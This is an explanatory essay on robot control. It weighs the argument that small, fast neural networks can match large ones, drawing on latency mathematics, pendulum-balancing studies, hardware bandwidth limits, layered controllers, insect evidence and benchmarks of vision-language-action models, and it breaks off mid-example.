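# Small, fast, cheap models for control tasks, and the argument from insects and nervous systems

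## The argument in five premises

A moving robot must repeatedly choose its next movement from its latest sensor readings before the situation changes. Engineers can give that job to one large neural network, several small ones, or a mixture. Large networks can interpret a cluttered room and follow spoken instructions, but they are slower than small networks, which hold far less knowledge. Some roboticists have long argued, most often citing insects as evidence, that speed matters a great deal for moving a body and that enough small, fast networks can do the work of a large, slow one.

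The American company Figure makes humanoid robots whose control networks differ widely in speed. The large network in *Helix*, an earlier version of the company's control system, has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs seven to nine times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version, in which a network of 10 million parameters handles balance and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. This network is 700 times smaller than the large one and sends more than a hundred commands in the time the large one takes to run once.

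### Terms

A control task involves repeatedly choosing actions, based on fresh measurements, to keep a changing system doing what someone wants. Balancing and keeping a car in its lane are both control tasks. When the system is a physical or simulated body, the task is called embodied control. Control tasks depend on feedback, which means that the result of the last action affects the next one. For example, a person in the shower feels the water and adjusts the tap. The function that turns observations into actions is called the policy. A thermostat has a very simple policy, which is to switch the heating on below 19 degrees. In a modern robot, the policy is often a neural network.

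Loop rate and latency both describe how fast a policy is, and they are easy to confuse. Loop rate is how many times a second the policy issues a new action, in hertz (Hz). A driver who looks up from a phone once every two seconds is steering at 0.5 Hz. Latency is the time from a measurement to the action based on it. A streamed football match can arrive at 50 pictures a second and still be half a minute behind the broadcast received through an aerial.

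Robots can be in the same position. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) modelled a robot that sends its camera images over a 4G connection to a distant data centre. If the robot waits for each reply before sending the next images, it gets fewer than four replies a second. If it sends images without waiting, it gets about 50, but every action is still based on images more than a quarter of a second old.

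A network's capacity is how complex a function it can represent, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of it. A thermostat with one dial can hold only one temperature, but giving it more numbers to set, one for each hour, lets it follow a timetable.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, usually has billions of parameters and has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is built on a model of images and text, and it turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. When someone asks for "the desert item", a robot running Figure's VLA picks up a toy cactus. Large VLAs typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per run, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

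### The premises

The argument has two main sources. One is the robotics of Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT in the 1980s, which Brooks and Flynn (1989), in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, turned into a proposal for exploring planets with swarms of small autonomous rovers. The other is a much more recent online discussion of what large AI models cost to run, in which one participant suggested that animals need big brains partly because they have to act quickly, and that robots might get by with small networks. Neither source sets the reasoning out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

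1. Acting late costs performance.
2. On given hardware, smaller models produce their output sooner.
3. Many motor skills need little capacity.
4. Simple, fast controllers, stacked in control layers, can add up to competent behaviour.
5. Animals, and insects above all, work this way and succeed.

A rover that people steer from Earth waits minutes or hours for each correction, and Brooks and Flynn argued that a rover reacting to its own force sensors would cope far better with uncertain ground. The delays in today's VLA robots are tiny by comparison, but still noticeable. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues describe visible stalls and late reactions, and remark that researchers often speed up their demonstration videos five to ten times to make the motion look smooth. How much a delay matters depends on the task. A robot can be slow to pick up a plate from a counter, but it has to react quickly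 if it starts to fall over.

The premise about size and speed has better numerical evidence. Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated that latency grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. They estimated that on a Jetson Thor, a computer that a robot can carry on board, a VLA could run at most 19 times a second with 2.7 billion parameters, 3.9 times with 9.1 billion, and 2.1 times with 16.7 billion. On a different chip, a carefully tuned program reached 73 to 83 percent of the speed their method predicted.

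An engineer can get around this premise, though, by taking the large model out of the fast loop, and most of the interesting robots do some version of this. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) splits a robot's policy into a large model that interprets the scene and a small one that produces the movements, and runs each at its own rate. The control rate then depends only on the small model, however large the other one is. The drawback is that the small model combines fresh images with an interpretation that is one large-model run out of date. A model's size limits the loop rate only if the model is inside the loop, so someone who likes large models can accept the premise about speed and still use them.

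The argument probably depends most on the premise about capacity. Without it, the premises that delay hurts and that small models are quicker establish only a trade-off, because a small model acts sooner but may well choose worse. The trade-off disappears only where the small model's choices are about as good as a larger model's. Figure's balance network may be such a case, since Figure says its 10 million parameters replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. But the premise covers only motor skills, such as staying upright while carrying a bowl. It doesn't imply that a small network could recognise a toy cactus as a desert item. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a useful job consists of motor skills and how much requires this kind of recognition.

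The argument also needs a claim about layering, because even a full set of motor skills doesn't make a robot useful. Brooks's answer was the subsumption architecture, in which each simple control layer links sensors directly to motors and higher layers override lower ones. Robots his group built this way walked over rough terrain and collected empty soda cans from desks, with no central model of the world and no planning in the usual sense.

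The animals serve mainly as evidence for the claims about capacity and layering, rather than as a further step in the argument, because they are existing systems that fit those claims. *Insect-inspired AI for autonomous robots* (de Croon, Dupeyroux and colleagues, 2022) puts the honeybee at about a million neurons and the smallest flying wasps at fewer than 10,000, with brains that consume a few milliwatts. Those are small numbers for animals that fly, feed and find mates.

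Neuron counts do not convert into parameters. De Croon and colleagues caution that neurons are not directly comparable even between species. They also attribute much of insects' success to things outside the brain: bodies light enough to survive a crash, eyes suited to fast motion, and, in social insects, the colony. Putting a bee-sized network in a heavy, fragile robot would therefore copy only part of the insect's solution.

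### Small, fast, cheap and many

People often present the argument as a slogan about small, fast, cheap models, and suggest that one can have many of them. These four properties tend to go together, but none guarantees the others, and people regularly use evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

A model can be small without being fast. Jiang and colleagues count a 2.7-billion-parameter VLA as small, and they calculate that it needs 3.2 milliseconds per run on a B100, an expensive data-centre chip. They calculate that a version that is no bigger, but generates its output one number at a time, as a chatbot generates words, would need 328 milliseconds, because predicting 50 future actions for 14 joints takes 700 steps in a row.

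Making a large model fast is mostly a matter of money. On the B100, the VLA with 16.7 billion parameters runs about 40 times a second, twice as fast as a model one-sixth its size runs on the Jetson Thor. *LLMs can be faster* describes an extreme hypothetical case, an expensive, tightly integrated single machine that achieves very low latency by using a gigawatt of power in a pool of coolant.

On a Jetson Thor, which is much more modest hardware, the same 16.7-billion-parameter model is still large and runs slowly, about twice a second. "Cheap" can refer to the price of the chip, the electricity, or the cost of training, and a system can be low on one of these and high on another. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* scores pairs of models and chips separately on cost, energy and time, and reports that well-chosen smaller chips can beat flagship ones on cost and energy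 while still being fast enough for control. Figure's balance network takes very little computing power to run, but Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel.

As for "many", Brooks's can-collecting robot, Herbert, had 24 slow processors, each able to send at most ten short messages a second. Figure has also used more than one model at once, running identical copies of Helix, each with 7 billion parameters, on two robots that put away groceries together.

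The meanings of the words have also changed since 1989. Brooks and Flynn used "fast" and "cheap" to describe space missions that would go from idea to launch in a short time, with mass-produced rovers of one or two kilograms. "Many" meant many rovers. Anyone who cites the paper to support using many small networks inside one robot is relying on the subsumption architecture described in the middle of the paper, not on its title.

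### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the five premises can still disagree about what follows, because the premises are vague about how many skills and how much behaviour they cover. People have drawn at least three conclusions from them.

The weak conclusion is that small models suffice for the fastest control layer, which handles balance and contact. Supporting it requires small networks doing that job on real bodies, preferably several different ones, and some sign that a bigger network in the same role would not do noticeably better. Figure's robot is the right kind of evidence, but weaker than it looks. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates and did not disclose how many attempts the footage took. The weak conclusion is also compatible with the view that everything difficult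 happens in the higher-level 7-billion-parameter network.

The middle conclusion is that layered small models match large ones over a wide range of embodied tasks. Supporting it requires a head-to-head comparison on the same tasks and hardware, rather than just a working robot. The comparison should include objects and instructions that neither side met in training, since that is where a large model's knowledge should help. *TurboVLA* provides some of this evidence. It reports a VLA with 0.2 billion parameters and a latency of 31 milliseconds that succeeds on 97.7 percent of trials in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, matching or beating much larger models. This is real evidence against the idea that manipulation always needs billions of parameters. But it comes from one benchmark, in simulation, where scores are so close to 100 percent that a better model could score only slightly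 higher. TurboVLA is also a single small model, so its results provide little evidence about layering.

The strong conclusion is that embodied control needs no large model at any stage, including training. Watching the finished robot cannot settle this, because a large model may have been used to train it. Figure says it used a model that processes images and text to write the instructions for its roughly 500 hours of demonstrations. A robot trained on that data would depend partly on a large model, even if it ran only small ones. Distillation also relies on a larger model during training, since a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A distilled robot that performed well would support the middle conclusion and count against the strong one.

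Brooks's robots meet the strong standard, since people programmed them by hand, but only over a narrow range of behaviour. The participant in the online discussion proposed running capable networks without a time limit in a paused simulation, then training fast networks to copy them, and was not defending the strong standard. Insects are hard to classify. No larger brain teaches a bee to fly, but evolution has had some 480 million years to shape insect wiring, and the five premises don't settle whether that counts as a resource-intensive training stage.

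## What delay costs a feedback loop, and why model size causes delay

The first two of the five premises are that acting late worsens performance and that smaller models produce their output sooner. They are the easiest to check, since most of the work is arithmetic, and both are broadly true. Delay matters most when controlling a system that tends to fall over, and smaller models are reliably faster only when compared with larger models that are otherwise built alike.

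### How an error grows while the controller waits

Control engineers' favourite example is the inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a light rod that stays up only if someone keeps moving the base, like a broom balanced on a palm. Near the upright position, gravity accelerates the weight away from the vertical in proportion to how far it already leans. Anything whose acceleration is proportional to its own size ends up growing exponentially, so a small lean grows as e^(pt), where t is the time and e is about 2.718. The growth rate p is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and L is the length of the rod. (A pendulum that starts at rest leans a little more slowly at first, then settles into this pattern.)

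For a 1 m rod, p is about 3.1 per second. With a latency of 0.1 seconds, an error grows by a factor of e^0.31, or about 1.4, before the first correction arrives. A lean of 1 degree becomes 1.4 degrees, which is easy to correct. For a 1 cm rod, p is about 31 per second, and with the same latency a lean of 1 degree becomes about 23 degrees, which is almost impossible to correct.

Small bodies that balance need faster feedback loops than large ones. The time available to react shrinks with the square root of the body's length, so a body 100 times shorter has to react in a tenth of the time. An insect standing on six legs mostly avoids this problem because it isn't balancing like an inverted pendulum.

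The longest workable delay depends on the controller. A simple one pushes back in proportion to the lean and to how fast the lean is changing. According to *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019), this kind of feedback can work only if p times the delay is below √2, or about 1.41. That allows delays of up to 0.45 seconds for the 1 m pendulum and 0.045 seconds for the 1 cm one. Equivalently, the pendulum has to be longer than the distance a dropped stone falls during the delay, about 5 cm for a delay of a tenth of a second.

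Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether this limit applies to people. They asked 27 people to balance a simulated stick on a screen by moving a mouse. People took about 0.27 seconds to react and the computer took 0.12 seconds, and the researchers added delays of up to 0.3 seconds. If the theory is right, the shortest stick a person can balance should grow with the square of the total delay. A curve of that shape fitted the results well for 21 of the 27 people.

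Everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum, though. The theory assumes that the controller responds with exactly the right strength, which people don't do. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 10 percent error in the response to the lean more than doubles the length of the shortest stick that the simple controller is guaranteed to balance, to about 1.7 m. A controller close to the √2 limit can tolerate almost no error, so a practical delay has to be well below that limit.

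A controller can go beyond √2 by predicting. It uses the pendulum's position a moment ago and the pushes it has made since to estimate where the pendulum is now. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) shows that a perfect predictor would cancel the delay completely, but adds that noise and errors in the controller's model rule out perfect prediction in practice. The paper also compares predictive control and simple delayed feedback with the movements of 31 people balancing a 90 cm stick on a track. Delayed feedback matched their behaviour better, even for the six who had practised for many days. An earlier study, however, found that experts balancing a stick on a fingertip do predict.

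Prediction complicates the case for small models, because accurate prediction requires a good model of the body, which may take more capacity. A larger network could partly make up for its delay by estimating the body's current state more accurately.

Prediction can compensate for delay only up to a point. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) considers a system with one unstable mode, meaning one way of moving in which errors grow by themselves. It proves that any linear controller for such a system, including a linear predictor, must in the worst case amplify measurement errors by a factor of at least e^(p × delay), where p is the rate at which errors grow. At a delay of 0.1 seconds, this minimum is again 1.4 for the 1 m pendulum and 23 for the 1 cm one. At the √2 limit, where p × delay = √2, it is about 4.

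Like delay, a limited view makes balancing harder. Leong and Doyle's formula has a second term, which applies when a person watches a point below the top of the stick and can't see the rest. For a light rod, watching only the midpoint multiplies the minimum amplification by almost six. For the 1 m pendulum, this restricted view does more harm than increasing the delay from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A slow controller with a good view can therefore have an advantage over a quick one with a poor view.

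Slowing the body down is an alternative to speeding up the controller. In the model of standing in *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance*, stiffening the ankles makes the body topple more slowly, so a disturbance grows less before the nervous system responds.

This suggests that a human-sized robot, with its weight about a metre above the ground, can tolerate delays of tens of milliseconds. Figure's balance network sends commands 1,000 times a second, which the pendulum model alone doesn't explain. The model leaves out feet striking the ground and joints driven by stiff motors, which involve much faster motion than toppling does.

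### Waiting for the next measurement

A controller that measures at intervals can't react to a disturbance until its next measurement. If disturbances come at random moments, the average wait is half the interval, and the longest is the whole interval. At 10 Hz, that means 50 milliseconds on average and 100 at worst before the policy starts computing, which is too long to balance the 1 cm pendulum. At 1,000 Hz, the average wait is half a millisecond.

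A higher loop rate reduces only this part of the delay. In the experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, the screen refreshed 60 times a second, which added an average delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The screen's slow response added another 64 milliseconds, and smoothing the mouse signal added 50. Doubling the refresh rate alone would have cut the computer's total delay from 122 milliseconds to about 118.

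### Few bits, but prompt ones

According to the data-rate theorem, a controller needs surprisingly little information to keep a pendulum upright. In its usual form, the theorem states that the controller must receive more bits per second than the sum of the unstable growth rates divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that several groups proved versions of the theorem for different kinds of linear system.

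The 1 m pendulum has a single unstable growth rate of 3.13 per second, so any uncertainty about its lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. One bit, such as "left half or right half of the range", halves that uncertainty. To keep up, the controller needs one bit every 0.22 seconds, or about 4.5 bits per second. For the 1 cm pendulum, it needs about 45 bits per second.

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti tested this in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019), using a real pendulum made from an 18 cm sheet of plywood with two small propellers to push it upright. Its growth rate was 7.32 per second, so the theorem requires 10.56 bits per second. With a delay of at most 6 milliseconds, they balanced it with one-bit messages totaling 8.66 bits per second.

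This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the timing of the messages also carried information. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the controller could infer the size of its error from a message's arrival. When the delay could reach 15 milliseconds, the timing carried less information, and each message needed 7 bits. According to an earlier theoretical paper, *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), the timing stops helping when the delay reaches 1/p, about a third of a second for the 1 m pendulum. *Event-triggered stabilization of disturbed linear systems over digital channels* (Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and colleagues, 2018) also found that with much longer delays, this method needs more bits than the theorem's minimum.

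So balancing takes very little information, provided it arrives promptly. This is only weak evidence that a small network can do the job, because the theorem counts bits about the robot's lean, and a robot with a camera has to work out its lean from pictures. One colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for VLAs, contains about 1.2 million bits, and the theorem doesn't establish how large a network is needed to find the few useful ones. It doesn't cover planning either, since the 4.5 bits per second that keep a robot upright don't help it decide whether to walk around a chair or move it.

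### Why a large network takes longer

To run a network, a chip has to fetch the weights (parameters) from memory. A data centre can fetch each weight once and use it for many customers' requests at the same time. A robot usually has only its own latest observation to process, so its batch size, the number of inputs processed together, is one. Each run takes at least as long as reading all the weights. That time is their total size in bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

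According to the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots, has a bandwidth of about 203 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Rounding this to 200 GB/s and assuming 2 bytes per parameter gives the following minimum times.

| Parameters | Size of the weights | Shortest possible run | Most runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 70 ms | 14 |
| 80 million | 160 MB | 0.8 ms | 1,250 |
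| 10 million | 20 MB | 0.1 ms | 10,000 |

This hardware could not run the 7-billion-parameter network 1,000 times a second, however good the software. To reach that rate, engineers would have to store the weights in fewer bytes or in faster memory. The smallest network could be faster than the table shows, because its 20 MB of weights may fit in the fast memory on the chip.

Real models usually take longer than these minimum times. A VLA also has to do a lot of arithmetic on its camera images, which can take longer than reading the weights. π0.5, one of the most widely used VLAs, has about 4 billion parameters. Reading them once on an Orin would take about 41 milliseconds, which would allow 24 runs a second. With the arithmetic included, the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* puts π0.5 close to or beyond the Orin's limit at 5 runs a second.

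*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 VLAs on two computers small enough for a robot. On the Jetson Thor, a newer chip than the Orin, the times ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9 percent of the variation on the Thor and 15 percent on the other computer. The fastest model had 0.88 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the smallest.

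Jiang and colleagues calculated that latency grows roughly in proportion to size, which seems to contradict this, but they enlarged a single design. Xu and colleagues compared designs that need anything from one pass through the network to a separate pass for each piece of the output.

VLA-0, the slowest model on the Thor, writes its actions as 208 pieces and reads all its weights once for each piece. It has 3.75 billion parameters, and the Thor reads 273 GB/s, so one reading takes about 27 milliseconds and 208 readings take 5.7 seconds. The measured time was 6.3 seconds, so the weight-reading rule gives a close estimate here once the number of readings is included. GR00T N1.7 is nearly as large but needs far fewer readings, and it was 53 times faster.

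Better software can also reduce delay a lot without removing any parameters. Xu and colleagues cut the latency of π0.5 on the Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds, partly by storing its weights in 4 bits each, which slightly changed its actions. If the model runs continuously at that speed, it takes at most 88 milliseconds to respond to a disturbance, up to 44 for the next run to begin and 44 for it to finish. In that time, an error in the 1 m pendulum grows by a factor of about 1.3. The network's delay is therefore short enough for a VLA with 4 billion parameters to balance a metre-long pendulum, if it had learned how.

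Some of the remaining delay does not depend on the network's size. GR00T N1.7's delay fell to 46 milliseconds, and 39 percent of that was spent preparing the images and the instruction on the CPU.

### Depth and width

A network's delay depends on its shape as well as its size. A network consists of layers of artificial neurons, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The neurons within a layer don't depend on each other, so with enough hardware they can all compute at once, but the layers have to compute in order. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) gives the delay of a network with N layers as τN, however wide the layers are, if every neuron takes a time τ and all of them work in parallel.

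Suppose each layer of a network takes 1 millisecond to run, whatever its width. A network of 40 layers then produces its output in 40 milliseconds. A network of 20 layers, each twice as wide, takes only 20 milliseconds but has about twice as many parameters, because doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of connections in a layer. This reasoning is behind the suggestion that animals need big brains partly because they have to act quickly.

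On a single chip with limited bandwidth, the result is the opposite. The wider network takes about twice as long because it has twice as many weights to read. To benefit from width, an engineer has to add memory bandwidth along with the neurons, for example by dividing each layer among several chips. The chips then need time to exchange results after every layer.

Pipelining is another way to use parallel hardware. When the first layer finishes processing one observation, it starts on the next while the second layer processes the earlier one. In the 40-layer example, this raises the output from 25 answers a second to 1,000 and shortens the wait for the next measurement, but each answer is still based on an observation 40 milliseconds old.

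Anokin and colleagues partly remedied the delay by adding shortcuts that let fresh observations skip some layers, so that part of the network's output depends on newer information. They also gave the network a record of past observations. Networks with such shortcuts did well in four simulated movement tasks and a set of simplified Atari games. Removing layers would also cut the delay, but it would reduce the network's capacity.

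A fast model therefore does not have to be small. The B100 has about 40 times the memory bandwidth of the Orin, and Jiang and colleagues calculated that even a hypothetical VLA with 81 billion parameters could run on it 9.6 times a second. The premise about size applies to a robot that has to carry its own modest chip and battery. For that robot, a small network is by far the easiest way to get a fast loop.

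### Combining a fast layer with an accurate one

If speed and accuracy compete for the same resources, a designer can build one controller with the best compromise or two controllers with different compromises. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2019; published in PNAS in 2021) shows when two are better. The paper is about nerves, but the mathematics applies to any controller with the same trade-off.

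A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which are quick, or many thin ones, which carry more information but are slower. In the paper's simple model of steering along a path, the largest error is at least T + 1/(2^R − 1), where T is the delay in time steps and R is the number of bits the nerve carries per step. This error grows linearly with delay, rather than exponentially, because a vehicle that has drifted sideways doesn't drift further on its own. The second term is the error from coarse signals, and it shrinks quickly as R rises.

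The paper's calculations use a nerve that carries an extra 0.1 bits per step for each step of delay. With a delay of 1 step, the formula gives an error of about 15, nearly all of it from coarse signals. With a delay of 10 steps, the error is 11, nearly all of it from the delay itself. The error is lowest, at about 7, when the delay is about 4 steps.

If the rider can see a bend 20 steps ahead, a delay of up to 20 steps adds no error, and a slow nerve carrying 2 bits per step brings the error down to a third of a unit. A rider on a rough path faces both bends, which are visible in advance, and bumps, which aren't. The best design is then a quick, coarse reflex for the bumps and a slow, precise planner for the bends. In the calculations, this pair did better than two controllers that both used the same compromise between speed and precision.

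Nakahira and colleagues also had four people use a steering wheel to follow a winding path on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. The error with bends and jolts together was close to the sum of the errors with each alone, as expected if separate layers handle them, though the two correlated only moderately over time (0.57). The group was small, and the participants sat in a stable chair. The researchers point out that on a real bicycle, bumps would also shake the rider's view of the path, and the errors might no longer simply add up.

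If you hold your head still and wave a hand in front of your face, the hand begins to blur at one or two waves a second. If you instead hold the hand still and shake your head, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 shakes a second. The same eye muscles work in both cases, but following the hand depends on vision, which is slow and precise, while a much faster reflex from the inner ear compensates for head movements.

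*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021), a later paper with a similar theory, describes the general principle as combining a faster, less accurate layer with a slower, more accurate one to make a system both fast and accurate. This supports only part of the argument for small models. A robot benefits from a small, quick network for events it can't anticipate, but under this theory it also needs the slow layer. In the steering model, the slow layer has by far the lower error whenever there is enough warning.

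## Speed against quality of decision: experiments, and how large models keep time

Calculations about delay leave out the quality of each decision, so the argument for small models also needs experiments in which both speed and judgment affect the result. The clearest are in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play a fighting game and trade shares.

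### The best size was in the middle

Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also varied the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number in the network. Lower precision makes a network faster, but the rounding makes its choices worse. To get speeds between those of 8-bit and 4-bit networks, they ran the layers that rounding harms least in 4 bits and the rest in 8.

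They defined the total reward as

r = Σ R(a(t + Δ) | E(t + Δ)).

Here t is the time of an observation, Δ is the model's latency, a is the action it chooses and E is the state of the world. The model chooses its action based on the world at time t, but the action's score R depends on the world at t + Δ, so an action that was perfect at t can score nothing if the world has changed by then.

In *Street Fighter*, each pair of models played 40 matches. The ratings below use the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

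| Parameters | Average bits | Latency | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | 5.99 |
| 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | -0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | -1.25 |

The fastest model in the table, with 1.5 billion parameters, came last. A move in the game takes about 200 milliseconds to play out, so a model gains nothing by answering faster than that. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered in well under 200 milliseconds but was less capable than the others. The winner took 195 milliseconds, which was just fast enough. The best choice for this game seems to be the largest model that can answer within the time a move takes.

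In the two rows with almost the same latency, 349 and 354 milliseconds, the model with 7 billion parameters did better than the one with 3 billion. So even in a simple fighting game, more capacity helped when it added little or no delay.

Kang and colleagues also had the 3-billion-parameter model play against its own 16-bit version at several levels of compression. With 8 bits throughout, it took 222 milliseconds and won 29 of 40 matches. With 30 percent of its layers in 4 bits, it took 200 milliseconds and won 32, a difference that could easily be luck. With 60 percent of its layers in 4 bits, it took 178 milliseconds but won only 5, a drop too large to be luck.

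Larger models did better in the trading test, which replayed one day's prices for two stocks, Nvidia and Amazon. Whenever the gap between the buying and selling price passed 2 percent, each model decided whether to trade, and the quicker ones got better prices. The 14-billion-parameter model earned 17.20 percent in the day when it took 1,302 milliseconds to respond, 23.14 percent at 801 and 26.52 percent at 713. Compressing it further cut the response time to 623 milliseconds but halved the profit.

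The 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed. It lost 3.28 percent when it answered in 619 milliseconds and 12.94 percent when it answered in 394. Kang and colleagues suggest that answering faster can make a model that trades badly lose money faster.

A one-day return of 26 percent is weak evidence about real markets. Simulated trading often overstates returns, and *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents reported transaction costs. Kang and colleagues also published only the best compression setting for each model, chosen on the same tests, and they added examples to the game's prompts to help the smaller models. The evidence comes from one family of models, a few dozen matches per pair and a single trading day, and none of the models controlled a physical body. It is still good evidence that the best model size can lie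 between the extremes and that it depends on the task.

### Games and kitchens that keep moving

A model can also answer faster by thinking less, without being any smaller. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared two DeepSeek models of the same size. V3 answers promptly, while R1 first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Both played three games (crossing a road, steering a snake and cooking with a partner) that kept running while the models worked out their moves.

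V3's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, and R1's fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per move shrank. The best arrangement ran both at once, with V3 choosing each move after reading whatever R1 had written so far. Its score fell only to 0.50 on the hardest games and 0.58 at the fastest pace.

This supports combining a fast process with a slow one, but the fast process was a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The pace was also slow, with games advancing once every six minutes when Wen and colleagues repeated the test against a real clock.

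Training also affects how well a model copes with a faster game. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on versions of *Frogger* and *Snake*. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one by one. A model trained on paused games lost at least 97 percent of its reward when the game moved on every 50 tokens instead of every 400. They then trained the same model on games that kept running, inserted new observations into its reasoning as they arrived, and gradually raised the pace. This version lost 18 percent on the kinds of task it had practised and 31 percent on a new one.

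They also trained a version that acted at once, without reasoning. The pace hardly affected it, but on the tasks used in training its reward was on average 33 percent lower than that of the model trained to reason under time pressure. So a model may fail in real time because it was never trained under time pressure, and a smaller network is only one possible remedy.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model OpenAI released in September 2026, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By November, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every model built specifically for robots.

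Unlike a painting, a walking robot keeps moving while the model thinks. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts. It sent positions for the arm's hand, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot directly at 50 Hz, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model could not keep up.

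Zhao Hang, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, spoke about this at CoRL 2026, a robot-learning conference. *CoRL 2026 青年最高荣誉唯一华人得主清华赵行* (邓, 2026) reports the talk in Chinese. Zhao cited a simulated benchmark in which Astra completed 66 percent of tasks, against 28 percent for the VLA π0.5. But each call to Astra took 18 seconds, and the robot spent 97 percent of its time waiting, which the benchmark didn't count.

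Zhao then ran a test in which thinking time counted, with five tasks in simulated kitchens and a limit of 50 seconds for each. With unlimited thinking time, a large model that directly controlled the robot and an "agentic" version that could also use software tools each succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Under the time limit, their success rates fell to 15 and 20 percent respectively. At 18 seconds per model call, 50 seconds is enough for only two complete decisions.

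Zhao concluded that a slow model is fine if it hands frequent control to something faster, for example by choosing among skills that small networks carry out. In the kitchens, that took about four calls per task. The conclusion fits the numbers, though Zhao is not neutral, being also chief technology officer of a robot company that develops its own VLAs.

### Planning several actions at once

Defenders of large models can reply that a model doesn't have to run once for every action. Most VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, in each run. π0.5 produces 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement for a robot that acts at 50 Hz.

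The simplest method is for the robot to carry out part of a chunk, then stop and wait for the next one, which makes it move in bursts. To avoid the pauses, the model can start computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two chunks may not fit together. If the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one takes it under, switching between them mid-movement produces a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm straight into the obstacle.

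Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solved much of this problem with a method called real-time chunking. It works like filling in the missing part of a photograph:

1. The system estimates how many actions the robot will perform before the next run finishes.
2. It fixes those actions, since the robot is going to perform them anyway.
3. The model generates a new chunk that has to begin with the fixed actions. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps, and at each step the method pulls the beginning of the chunk towards the fixed values.
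4. The method pulls the next part of the chunk towards the old plan as well, but less and less strongly, and leaves the end free.

The new chunk therefore continues the movement already under way, while its later actions can respond to the latest images. The extra calculation raised the latency of π0.5 from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a later version that gives the model the fixed actions during training, so it doesn't need the extra calculation at each step.

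Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots that lit a candle with a match, plugged in network cables, made a bed, folded clothes and put dishes in a sink. The comparison with other methods took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. With real-time chunking, the robots completed the same motion about 20 percent faster than when they stopped between chunks. They also made fewer mistakes, so they still did better when the pauses were subtracted.

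They then added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay. Robots that stopped between chunks got steadily slower as the delay grew, and those that averaged overlapping chunks shook so badly that they triggered their safety stop. Real-time chunking showed no loss in performance, even with a total delay of more than 300 milliseconds.

This is the best evidence against a general claim that acting late worsens performance. In shirt folding, much of the harm came from pauses and jerks, which better scheduling removed. But a shirt mostly stays still, and fresh information was still valuable in simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, where real-time chunking did better the more often it replaced its plan.

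### When an object slips

Suppose a model takes 100 milliseconds per run and controls a robot that acts at 50 Hz, or once every 20 milliseconds. The robot then takes five actions during each run. Suppose also that each run produces a one-second chunk of actions and that a new run starts every 200 milliseconds.

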